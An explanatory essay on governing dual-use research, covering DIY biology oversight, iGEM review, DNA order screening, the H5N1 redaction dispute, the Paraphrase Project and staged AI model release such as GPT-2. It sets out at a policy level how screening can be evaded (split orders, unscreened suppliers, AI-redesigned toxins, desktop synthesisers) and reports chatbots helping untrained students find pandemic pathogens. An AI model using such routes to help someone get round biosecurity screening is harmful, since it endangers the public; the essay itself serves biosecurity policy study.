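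At Genspace, a community laboratory in Brooklyn, the directors assess each new member and each project. They consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when they lack the expertise to judge. Kuiken says a person who seems suspicious may not get in. A laboratory can do this modest vetting because it meets its members, but an online forum usually can't.

Most community laboratories allow only Biosafety Level 1 work, which poses no significant risk to healthy people. At least one, Counter Culture Labs in California, allows Level 2 work, which carries moderate risk. The Level 1 limit probably does more than the codes to prevent hazardous findings, since people who never handle dangerous pathogens are unlikely to discover how to make one more dangerous.

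A laboratory can ban a member who breaks its rules, but that person can carry on at home. Eireiner found that many Canadian DIY biologists work in home laboratories and talk about them openly, while some British and German DIY biologists avoid the subject. After Ask a Biosafety Expert closed, people working alone had almost nowhere to ask biosafety questions.

*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* proposes a voluntary review board for DIY biologists. The board would keep projects confidential on request and could also arrange liability insurance for people who submit them, much as the National Association of Rocketry in the United States does for its members. Insurance would give people who work alone a practical reason to seek review, but somebody would have to pay for it.

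### Police, regulators and licences

In 2004 and 2008 American agents raided basement laboratories because they suspected the owners had dangerous chemicals. From 2009 the FBI sent observers to DIY biology meetings and laboratories. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the rest were law enforcement.

The FBI later became friendlier. It organised annual conferences with safety training and sponsored iGEM, the biological engineering competition. Some laboratories began to tell agents about their events and experiments. Kuiken says that members now have someone to call about suspicious activity, and that agents have learned to tell a DIY laboratory from a methamphetamine laboratory.

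A police contact is useful for reporting a suspicious stranger, but much less so for people who want to know whether their own experiment is dangerous, because asking might make them suspects. Juul raised his worry about the authorities in 2014, years after the FBI began its outreach.

In Canada the main contact is the Public Health Agency, which hosted national meetings of DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. The Canadians Eireiner interviewed praised the agency warmly, partly because it had added no new rules. Their praise is good evidence that they would call the agency, but it doesn't show that the agency would hear about a dangerous project in time.

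European governments rely more on permission. Laboratories in Europe need a licence for genetic modification, according to the Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival*, and German law forbids gene editing outside licensed laboratories. British laboratories must notify the regulator of genetic modification work, and as of 2022 only two community laboratories, in Cambridge and London, had done so.

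A licence gives the regulator an address to inspect and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. It might also discourage amateurs, although one organiser Eireiner interviewed said no British policy had been a barrier. British DIY biology shrank after peaking around 2016 and 2017, and the organisers mostly blamed rents, lack of money and the pandemic. Licensing applies to laboratory work and doesn't cover what a licensed biologist may publish afterwards.

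### iGEM's safety and security programme

iGEM has the most developed system for reviewing projects by open participants. It barred amateur teams in 2009, but it now accepts community laboratories alongside school and university teams. It grew from five teams in 2004 to 400 in 2025, when about 4,600 students took part, according to the Hoover Institution. Reviewers have several chances to notice a dangerous project:

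| Step | What the team does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security form | Describes the project, its risks and its precautions before laboratory work, and again near the end | Certified biosafety professionals, who pass concerns to iGEM's safety committee |
| Check-in form | Asks permission to use anything that is not on a "white list" of safe organisms and parts | The safety committee |
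| Animal use form | Explains why the project needs animals | The safety committee |
| Project website | Publishes its methods, results and laboratory notes | Safety reviewers and competition judges |
| Parts registry | Submits pieces of DNA for others to reuse | A commercial partner, which screens them for hazards |

iGEM teams may not work with the two most dangerous groups of organisms or release anything outside the laboratory. The committee can disqualify a team immediately and readmit it once it changes its project. Under iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021), missing or incomplete forms can also lead to disqualification and referral to a conduct committee. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026), which has a seat on the committee that can readmit teams, explains that members also deal with problems that judges notice at the final event.

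iGEM's system works because teams want to compete. The organizers can refuse a medal to anyone who skips the review, so they do not need to know whether a student is trustworthy. A mailing list has no similar reward to withhold.

The system has still missed important projects. In 2016 a team from the University of Minnesota tried to build a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows. The team used yeast and did not produce a working drive, and experts told the press that the project was not dangerous. But iGEM learned about it only when the students arrived to present it.

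*iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) explains how iGEM students came to start a gene drive project in yeast before iGEM had a policy on gene drives. The students had filled in the safety form, but the professional who reviewed it did not flag the project. Yeast was not on any list of dangerous organisms, and many biosafety professionals had probably never heard of gene drives. The university's biosafety office did not know about the project either. iGEM's committee had discussed gene drives but had expected to have several years to write a policy. The students started only 11 months after researchers published the first demonstration in yeast.

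The committee drafted a policy during that year's event and published it in February 2017. Teams now need special permission to work on gene drives and must first discuss their plans with outside experts. Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee found that none was building a gene drive. After iGEM clarified its definition for 2019, no team declared a gene drive project in the next few years. This may mean the policy works, or that it deters teams from a field with benefits.

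Few other figures are available. iGEM does not seem to have published how many forms its reviewers flag or how many teams it disqualifies, so outsiders can't calculate how often reviewers find a problem.

The evidence on how much reviewers disagree is better. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to rate the misuse potential of four past iGEM projects. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project, and for some projects their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts also disagreed widely about what the teams should do.

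A 2018 iGEM project aimed to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches. The team had built in a way to limit the fungus's spread but had not considered whether someone could use the same methods to enhance other pathogens. iGEM regards this as a near miss and added new rules the next year.

With this much disagreement, the outcome may depend on who reads the form. If 30% of qualified reviewers would flag a certain project, a single reviewer will miss it 70% of the time. If three reviewers read it independently and any one of them can send it to the committee, they will all miss it only about 34% of the time. They will also raise more false alarms, but a false alarm only leads to a second look, so it does much less harm than it would if every reviewer had a veto. Greene and colleagues collected individual opinions, and real committees may agree more after discussion.

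### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers screen everyone who orders from them, whether or not the buyer belongs to a community or has signed a code. Software compares the requested genetic sequence with databases of known sequences, and a specialist examines the order if the sequence resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin. The supplier also checks whether the customer seems to have a legitimate use for the sequence.

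In the United States, screening is largely voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen their customers and to ship only to business addresses. A 2024 federal framework would have made screening a condition of research funding from April 2025. In May 2025, an executive order paused the framework and called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The National Institutes of Health kept to the 2024 version while other agencies stopped applying it, and the rules were still unsettled in 2026.

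Even if the framework had been in force, it would have reached self-funded hobbyists only indirectly, through suppliers that screened all their customers. But a community can set its own requirements without waiting for a law. iGEM, for example, requires gene drive teams to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders.

Screening leaks in several places:

- **Unscreened suppliers.** A buyer whom one company refuses can try another. Screening requires software and trained staff, so a company that skips it saves money.
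- **Split orders.** If a buyer divides an order among several companies, each sees only a part and may not recognise the whole. To catch this, companies would have to share information that customers expect them to keep confidential.
- **Gaps in the lists.** Software that looks for known threats can miss new ones, and the Paraphrase Project showed that AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software misses them.
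- **Desktop machines.** A laboratory that owns a DNA synthesiser doesn't need to place an order. Most of these machines make only short pieces, but they are improving.

Supplier screening has a weakness that resembles the unilateralist's curse. If nine out of ten suppliers refuse an order, a persistent buyer can still place it with the tenth, so the least careful supplier largely determines how well the system works. Screening still catches careless buyers and makes ordering harder for the rest.

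The address rule is weaker because it turns away honest people who work at home but not those who invent a company name. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* suggests licensing the buyers instead, perhaps through the community itself. In United States amateur radio, licensed volunteers already examine new applicants. A similar licence for DNA buyers would let amateurs prove their competence without a university post, though it would be little evidence of their intentions.

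Screening can also worry honest customers. In 2014 a member of the DIYbio mailing list wanted to order DNA to make bees resistant to viruses. He asked whether the order might put him on a blacklist and cause him trouble at an airport. Suppliers might reassure people like him by offering a clear way to ask about an order beforehand and to appeal against a refusal.

### How well the norms have worked

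Sundaram's *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) argues that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to overlook how much self-regulation and oversight already exist. The house rules and safety committees support this claim. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023) found no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories and judged the existing mix of self-regulation and law adequate for the time being.

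Few hazardous discoveries by DIY biologists are on record, so the movement's norms have rarely been tested. A Canadian interviewee told Eireiner that, apart from education and some new equipment, the movement had "not too much to show for it". The near misses at iGEM are the closest thing to a test, and reviewers did not notice at least one of them until the end.

A clean record is also less informative about rare disasters than about ordinary accidents. Suppose 3,000 DIY biologists have worked without a serious incident, and each had the same independent chance of causing one. At the usual 95% confidence level, that chance could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would be tolerable for a small spill but not for a pandemic.

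### Are skills and tools changing the risk?

The argument that the past record is a poor guide had become stronger by 2026. People used to rely on three obstacles: amateurs lacked laboratory skills, equipment was hard to obtain, and suppliers controlled the materials. All three may be weakening. Community laboratories teach practical skills, and 3D printers can make some equipment cheaply. In 2026 authorities found an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas.

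AI adds to the concern. In an exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots to identify, within an hour, four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and companies unlikely to screen orders. In a later RAND test, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model designed DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein, and researchers confirmed in a laboratory that it worked.

The main reply is that knowing what to make is very different from being able to make it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* pointed out in 2014 that amateurs struggled with even rudimentary experiments because so much laboratory skill comes from practice. In Eireiner's more recent interviews, a British organiser likewise described laboratory training as a kind of apprenticeship, which is hard to reproduce outside an institution. However, Eireiner finished her interviews in September 2022, before today's chatbots were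 available to guide people through an experiment.

The evidence for the new argument also has gaps. The MIT exercise tested whether students could find information, and the RAND test used an easy target and had professionals do the laboratory work. Neither shows that an amateur with a chatbot could produce a dangerous virus. The Las Vegas case shows that someone can assemble a laboratory in a house, which Canadian hobbyists had already done legally. The more convincing concern is that AI will help people who already have some laboratory skill, and many DIY biologists have science degrees.

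Another reply is that amateurs are the wrong people to worry about. Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* accepts that community norms will not stop someone who wants to do harm, but notes that such a person could just as easily work in a university or a company. This argument favors mandatory DNA screening, which would apply to professionals and amateurs alike, over special rules for DIY biologists.

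## Publishing part of a finding and restricting the rest

The DIY biology codes do not specify how much of a dangerous result to publish. Professional biologists sometimes compromise by publishing the conclusion and withholding the details. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended this for two papers on bird flu. Less than four months later it withdrew most of this advice, at least partly because nobody could get the details to the people who needed them.

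### The H5N1 papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had infected few people by 2011, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* puts the death rate among them at over 50%. Scientists worried that it might start to spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu experiments.

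Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers but had no legal power over the journals. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board's members voted unanimously against full publication and advised the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. They wanted health officials to learn that H5N1 could cause a pandemic without giving anyone instructions for making the virus. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* says they did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need to know.

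However, there was no system for deciding who should receive the restricted details or for sending them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought experts together in Geneva, and they concluded that nobody could set one up quickly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information as an obstacle. After the meeting, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication.

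The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The US health secretary accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

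### Why the board reversed its advice

In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job.

The official reasons, given in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), were different. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They thought the details might help laboratories watch for similar changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse, and doubted its benefit because existing surveillance was unlikely to spot such a virus before it spread.

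The missing channel affected both papers equally, yet six members opposed publishing Fouchier's data and none opposed publishing Kawaoka's, which came from less virulent strains. The members' view of the danger clearly mattered too. In December the board could imagine giving the details only to flu specialists. By March it knew that, without a channel for doing so, redaction would keep the details from nearly everyone, including the laboratories that might look for the mutations in birds. Members therefore had to choose between publishing the details and suppressing them, and most had come to think the papers less dangerous than they first seemed. Both sides of the board still called for a way to give selected people controlled access.

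Other people gave less flattering explanations for the reversal. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, alleged in a leaked letter that government officials had picked the agenda and speakers to produce it. He complained that the board had heard how knowing the mutations would help surveillance but not how patchy surveillance was, CTV News reported. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler and Ledford for *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

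The board still supported partial publication to some extent, advising Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. CIDRAP News thought this probably referred to an unpublished result he had described at the meeting.

### What defenders and attackers need

Withholding details works best when defenders can act on the conclusion alone. The H5N1 papers were a hard case because some defenders also needed some of the details.

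| Part of the finding | In the H5N1 papers | Who needs it for defence | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The virus can become able to spread between mammals | Officials deciding whether to stockpile vaccine | Knowledge that the goal is achievable |
| Data | Which mutations the altered viruses carried | Laboratories checking samples from birds and people | A list of changes to copy |
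| Methods | How the teams made and tested the viruses | Scientists checking whether the result is right | A procedure to follow |

Some defenders need the same details that an attacker would want. A health minister can order vaccine without knowing any of the mutations, but a surveillance laboratory has to know which ones to look for. Cutting the mutations from the paper would withhold them from both the laboratory and the attacker, so the authors have to give different versions to different readers, a practice called tiered access.

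The conclusion can also be dangerous by itself. Before these experiments, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a skilled virologist who heard that they had succeeded would already know roughly where to start. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference before the board reviewed the paper, so redaction could no longer reduce what Bostrom calls the idea hazard.

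Other people can sometimes reconstruct the missing details, just as a capable programmer can write the exploit that a Linux researcher has held back. Redaction then delays them, and the length of the delay depends on how difficult the missing step is. Redaction also makes the paper less convincing, because readers can't check the result. Reviewers at *Science* raised this objection in 2025 about a study whose authors were better prepared for it.

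### The Paraphrase Project

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could disguise a toxin from the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. Horvitz and Wittmann used the tools to "paraphrase" ricin, a poisonous protein, generating thousands of versions with different amino acids but much the same predicted shape.

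Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested it on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none. "That's the moment where my heart froze up," he told The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The program compared orders with known toxins, and the altered versions were no longer similar enough to match.

A White House biosecurity official who read the case study at the workshop advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Horvitz and Wittmann instead borrowed the procedure of a computer emergency response team, the kind of group the US government first set up after the Morris worm. They told the companies that could fix the problem and a few trusted people in government. Beal kept asking whom else the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided to include people who already had the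 skills and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy would not stop those people.

Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. To test whether the patches worked on proteins other than ricin, the team paraphrased 72 proteins, including 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. They scored about 70,000 variants by how closely each one's predicted shape matched the original and by the confidence of that prediction. Variants that scored high on both were the most likely to be dangerous.

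Before the patches, results on the variants most likely to work differed widely between programs, and some programs flagged hardly any. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the patches, the programs flagged 97% of these variants on average. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the 97% depends on computer predictions about which ones would work. Some programs may also miss more than others, since the figure is an average.

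Around July 2024, the team gave the patch details to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' industry group. A preprint followed that December, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025. Coordinated disclosure worked here because, unlike the hazard in the H5N1 research, the flaw was in software that a small number of companies could fix.

Publication took much longer than the fix. Wittmann says the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to put in it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier that took part, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were two years old by then. He would like someone to repeat the test every six months, which would be impossible if each round needed two years of discussion.

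### The IBBIS tiers

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to *The Tech*. The reviewers wanted some of the details that the team had withheld. Horvitz resolved this by depositing them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that would decide whether each applicant could see them.

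Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research how the authors chose what to restrict. For each item they asked what a malicious person might do with it, and whether publishing it would add to the risk when the design tools were already free. This is a test of uplift, and it allowed them to publish much more than they had in the preprint. They sorted the rest into three tiers:

- The paraphrased protein sequences, which would save someone the trouble of generating them.
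- The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software flagged.
- The code for the whole process.

The screening record is treated as more dangerous than the sequences themselves because it shows which variants passed. If a program misses 3% of the plausible variants, someone who picks one at random has a 3% chance of getting it past that program, but someone with the record can choose one that passed. The record becomes much less useful once the companies update their software, so it makes sense that the agreement with IBBIS allows for declassification.

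Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely, and that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

The endowment addresses the problem that Berns described in 2012, when no agency would take on the work. It also makes the arrangement hard to copy. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe an unnamed organisation whose material closely matches what IBBIS holds. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly to pay lawyers to draft the agreements and deal with export controls. A volunteer community could quickly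 write similar rules but would struggle to pay anyone to apply them.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have asked for access, how many the committee has refused or how long it takes to decide. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks are too strict or too loose. There is better evidence that publishing more data made the paper more useful. Alexanian said protein designers who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biosecurity found this one much more convincing because it included results they could examine.

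### Controls on data and on tools

IBBIS controls material from a single study. Two proposals from early 2026 would apply tiered access to whole classes of material.

The first, Biosecurity Data Levels, appeared in *Science* in February. Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues modelled it on laboratory biosafety levels, with five tiers from BDL-0 to BDL-4 and more controls at each step. The controls apply only to new virology data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that they focus on experiments linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Most biological data would stay open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the plan.

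It rests on the idea that a biological AI model can do little with viruses if it wasn't trained on data about them. There is some evidence for this, since two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did markedly worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of the training. But Jassi Pannu, the paper's senior author, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that omitting data is a weak safeguard if the same data are on the internet, because anyone with a copy of the model can train it further. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the method worked in tests on open-weight protein models but might be undone by such further training.

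These results support controlling data before publication. They also show the limit of a rule that covers only new data, since data that are already public stay available. The rule is still sensible because nobody can recall the old data. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, considers it unresolved whether controls on data from human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover other biological data too.

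The other proposal, a framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI, covers AI tools trained on biological data. It sorts the tools into four risk levels and distinguishes between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through an application programming interface (API), where the model stays on the host's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
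|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
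| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens, with new experimental data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

API users face lighter checks because the host can watch for odd requests and keep safeguards in place, whereas someone with the full model can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Carter and Butchello also point out that if a model's code and training data are public, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent. Withholding only the trained model can still be effective when training is prohibitively expensive. The two proposals therefore depend on each other most for models that are cheap to train. A developer who publishes only the code of such a model gains little from withholding the rest if another laboratory has posted the training data.

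*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* objects that most academic promotion committees would not value a restricted release the way they value open-source software. Its author serves on such committees and says it took years to persuade them to give credit for open-source work. The laboratory would also have to pay to host the restricted model. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap computing for developers who restrict access. That would reduce the hosting cost but wouldn't help academics get promoted, so journals or funders would probably need to require restricted release before many academics adopted it.

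The three systems also differ in who decides and what someone can do about a refusal.

| | IBBIS tiers | Biosecurity Data Levels | NTI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Sequences, screening results and code from one study | New virology data, especially on what genetic changes do | Biological AI tools at levels 2 to 4 |
| Whom it checks | Everyone who asks for restricted material | People who want data in the restricted tiers | Users, more strictly for riskier tools and full copies |
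| Who decides | A committee of biosecurity experts | Expert panels set up by governments could grant exceptions | The developer or the platform that hosts the tool |
| After a refusal | IBBIS gives its reasons and invites a reply | A panel's exception might help, for instance in an outbreak | The criteria should be transparent, but there is no set appeal |

IBBIS treats refused applicants best, though their replies to a refusal apparently go back to the organisation that issued it. An independent appeal, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreak scores, would be a better check on a biased or overcautious committee.

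### Would the controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels might have put much of the early COVID-19 research in restricted tiers. For example, studies of how changes to the virus's spike protein affect its entry into cells link genes to dangerous traits, which is the kind of link the proposal targets. In January 2020, researchers needed data on the new virus as fast as possible. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March.

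Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this objection, and their expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, so a panel would have had to act before the case for lifting restrictions was clear. The panel might not have started meeting by then.

The objection is weaker for the vaccines than for later research. The controls focus on what mutations do, which a genome sequence alone does not reveal. The first vaccine designers relied on the genome and what they already knew about related viruses, so the controls might have delayed them little. Light checks can also allow fast sharing. Users of GISAID, a database of virus genomes, register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, and laboratories shared millions of coronavirus genomes through it during the pandemic.

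Heavier checks would have caused long delays. If a committee can vet 20 applicants a week and 400 laboratories apply as soon as an outbreak begins, the last of them will wait 20 weeks. Only about nine weeks passed between the release of the first genome and the declaration of a pandemic.

Most of that delay would disappear if the committee vetted laboratories before an outbreak, as linux-distros vets distributions before there is a flaw to report. Every approved laboratory could then receive restricted data on the first day, while the panel decided whether to make the data public. This seems safer than lifting all restrictions automatically, because many alarming outbreaks fade away but data released during them would stay public. It would still leave out capable researchers who had never thought to apply, and many of them join the work only once an outbreak begins. The H5N1 dispute had the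 same cause, since nobody had set up a channel for sharing restricted data in the years before it, and the experts in Geneva had to devise one during the argument.

### Applicants with no institution

Almost every check in these systems is easier for someone with a university post. An employer's email address shows that an applicant is a real person with colleagues, and gives the committee someone to call. A DIY biologist or independent programmer may have nothing comparable. Carter and Butchello accept that tests of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions, and they also worry about researchers at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in poorer countries.

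An unaffiliated applicant's chances under NTI's framework depend on the risk level:

- **Level 2.** Membership of a relevant group can replace an employer, so a community laboratory might count.
- **Level 3.** The host confirms the applicant's identity by a call or an official document. It then looks for publications, conference appearances or, failing those, a reasonable explanation.
- **Level 4.** The host checks the project itself, through grant papers, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the plans. Someone who pays for their own work at home may have none of these.

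API access lowers the requirements by one level, so a self-funded researcher who could not download a level 4 model might still be able to use it on the host's computers. Carter and Butchello do not mean their lists to be binding, and one of their interviewees wanted a human, rather than an automatic filter, to judge each case.

IBBIS's stated policy is more flexible. Alexanian said that applicants need either a recognisable institution or "some good explanation" of why they don't have one. The committee assumes that most people should get access and looks for reasons to rule someone out. This standard is generous but leaves a lot to the committee's judgement, and no published figures show whether unaffiliated applicants are approved.

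Refusing restricted material to all applicants without an institutional affiliation would be simpler than assessing each one, but it would improve safety less than it seems to. Suppose that 10% of applicants have no affiliation. If they are no more likely than other applicants to intend harm, refusing them stops only 10% of the dangerous applicants. Even if they are five times as likely to intend harm, it stops only about 36%. In both cases, every honest outsider loses access. An affiliation is much better evidence of someone's identity than of their intentions, so a committee that relies on it will turn away amateurs and may trust professionals too readily.

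Some researchers would rather not identify themselves to get access to restricted material. One person told Carter and Butchello that scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if a platform knew what they were studying. A platform run by the US government could also put off users in other countries. An independent nonprofit such as IBBIS may be easier to trust, but it still can't check users without their names, so people who work under pseudonyms can't get access.

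A biosecurity committee could borrow the vouching rule of linux-distros and let a sponsor vouch for an applicant. The sponsor could be the safety officer of a community laboratory or an established researcher who has worked with the applicant. Sponsors would risk their own access if the applicant leaked the material, so they would have a reason to be careful. This wouldn't help people who know nobody in the field. Their best option is probably to use the restricted material on the host's computers, without being able to download it.

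## Staged and restricted release of AI models

Tiered access limits who receives dangerous material, and AI developers have also tried to control when people receive it. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps and pauses between them to watch for misuse. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time.

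### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and fake accounts. It published the smallest of four versions and released the others over the next nine months.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
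| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger versions and a basic tool for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detection tool |

The pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Before releasing the full model, OpenAI also let four research groups study whether people believed its text, whether extremists could use it, how biased it was and how easily software could detect its output.

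Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text generated by GPT-2 on a 10-point scale. The three larger versions of the model scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size, and OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A group studying extremism showed that GPT-2 could be trained further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

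Detection went less well. OpenAI's best tool caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 written by people. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about 10.

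Many language researchers thought OpenAI had no need to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision and questioned the common belief that wider access to AI is always good.

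The critics who doubted that GPT-2 itself was dangerous were probably right. People had the 774-million-parameter version, whose text was nearly as convincing as the full model's, for months without any obvious wave of misuse. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, looks back on the decision. Clark compares it to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

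In a staged release, watching a small model helps only if the larger one is dangerous in similar ways. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, the earlier stages will give no warning of it. GPT-2's staged release didn't test this limit.

### Two replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to rebuild the full GPT-2 in the spring of 2019. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, and a Google programme gave him free use of its AI chips. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

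*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post, quotes Leahy's account of how he decided whether to release his model. He talked to three OpenAI employees for an hour and still wasn't convinced that he should withhold it. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, then argued that even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, someone would eventually build a model that was, and by then researchers would need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy withheld his model, although he still stood by most of his original reasons for releasing it.

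Leahy shared his reasoning and listened before he acted, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. He could do this in public because discussing a model's release, unlike discussing a jailbreak, doesn't reveal the dangerous part.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2. OpenAI helped him test it, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. In *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He withheld it partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because releasing it would undermine his message.

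That August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000 and said the students had never worked on language models before. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had also tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

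OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by then. If six groups each had an independent 20% chance of publishing, there was a 74% chance that at least one would. Persuading Leahy therefore did little to keep the full model out of circulation. Others had published larger models since August, but OpenAI waited until November to release the full GPT-2 because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

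### How much time a delay buys

Delaying a model's release gives defenders time until the developer releases it or someone else releases an equivalent, whichever comes first. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for about nine months, but an equivalent appeared after about six, so defenders had about six months. The benefit of a delay depends on how defenders use it, and in GPT-2's case they produced some studies and an inadequate detector. Defenders can do much more when a model can find software flaws, because they can use it to find and fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

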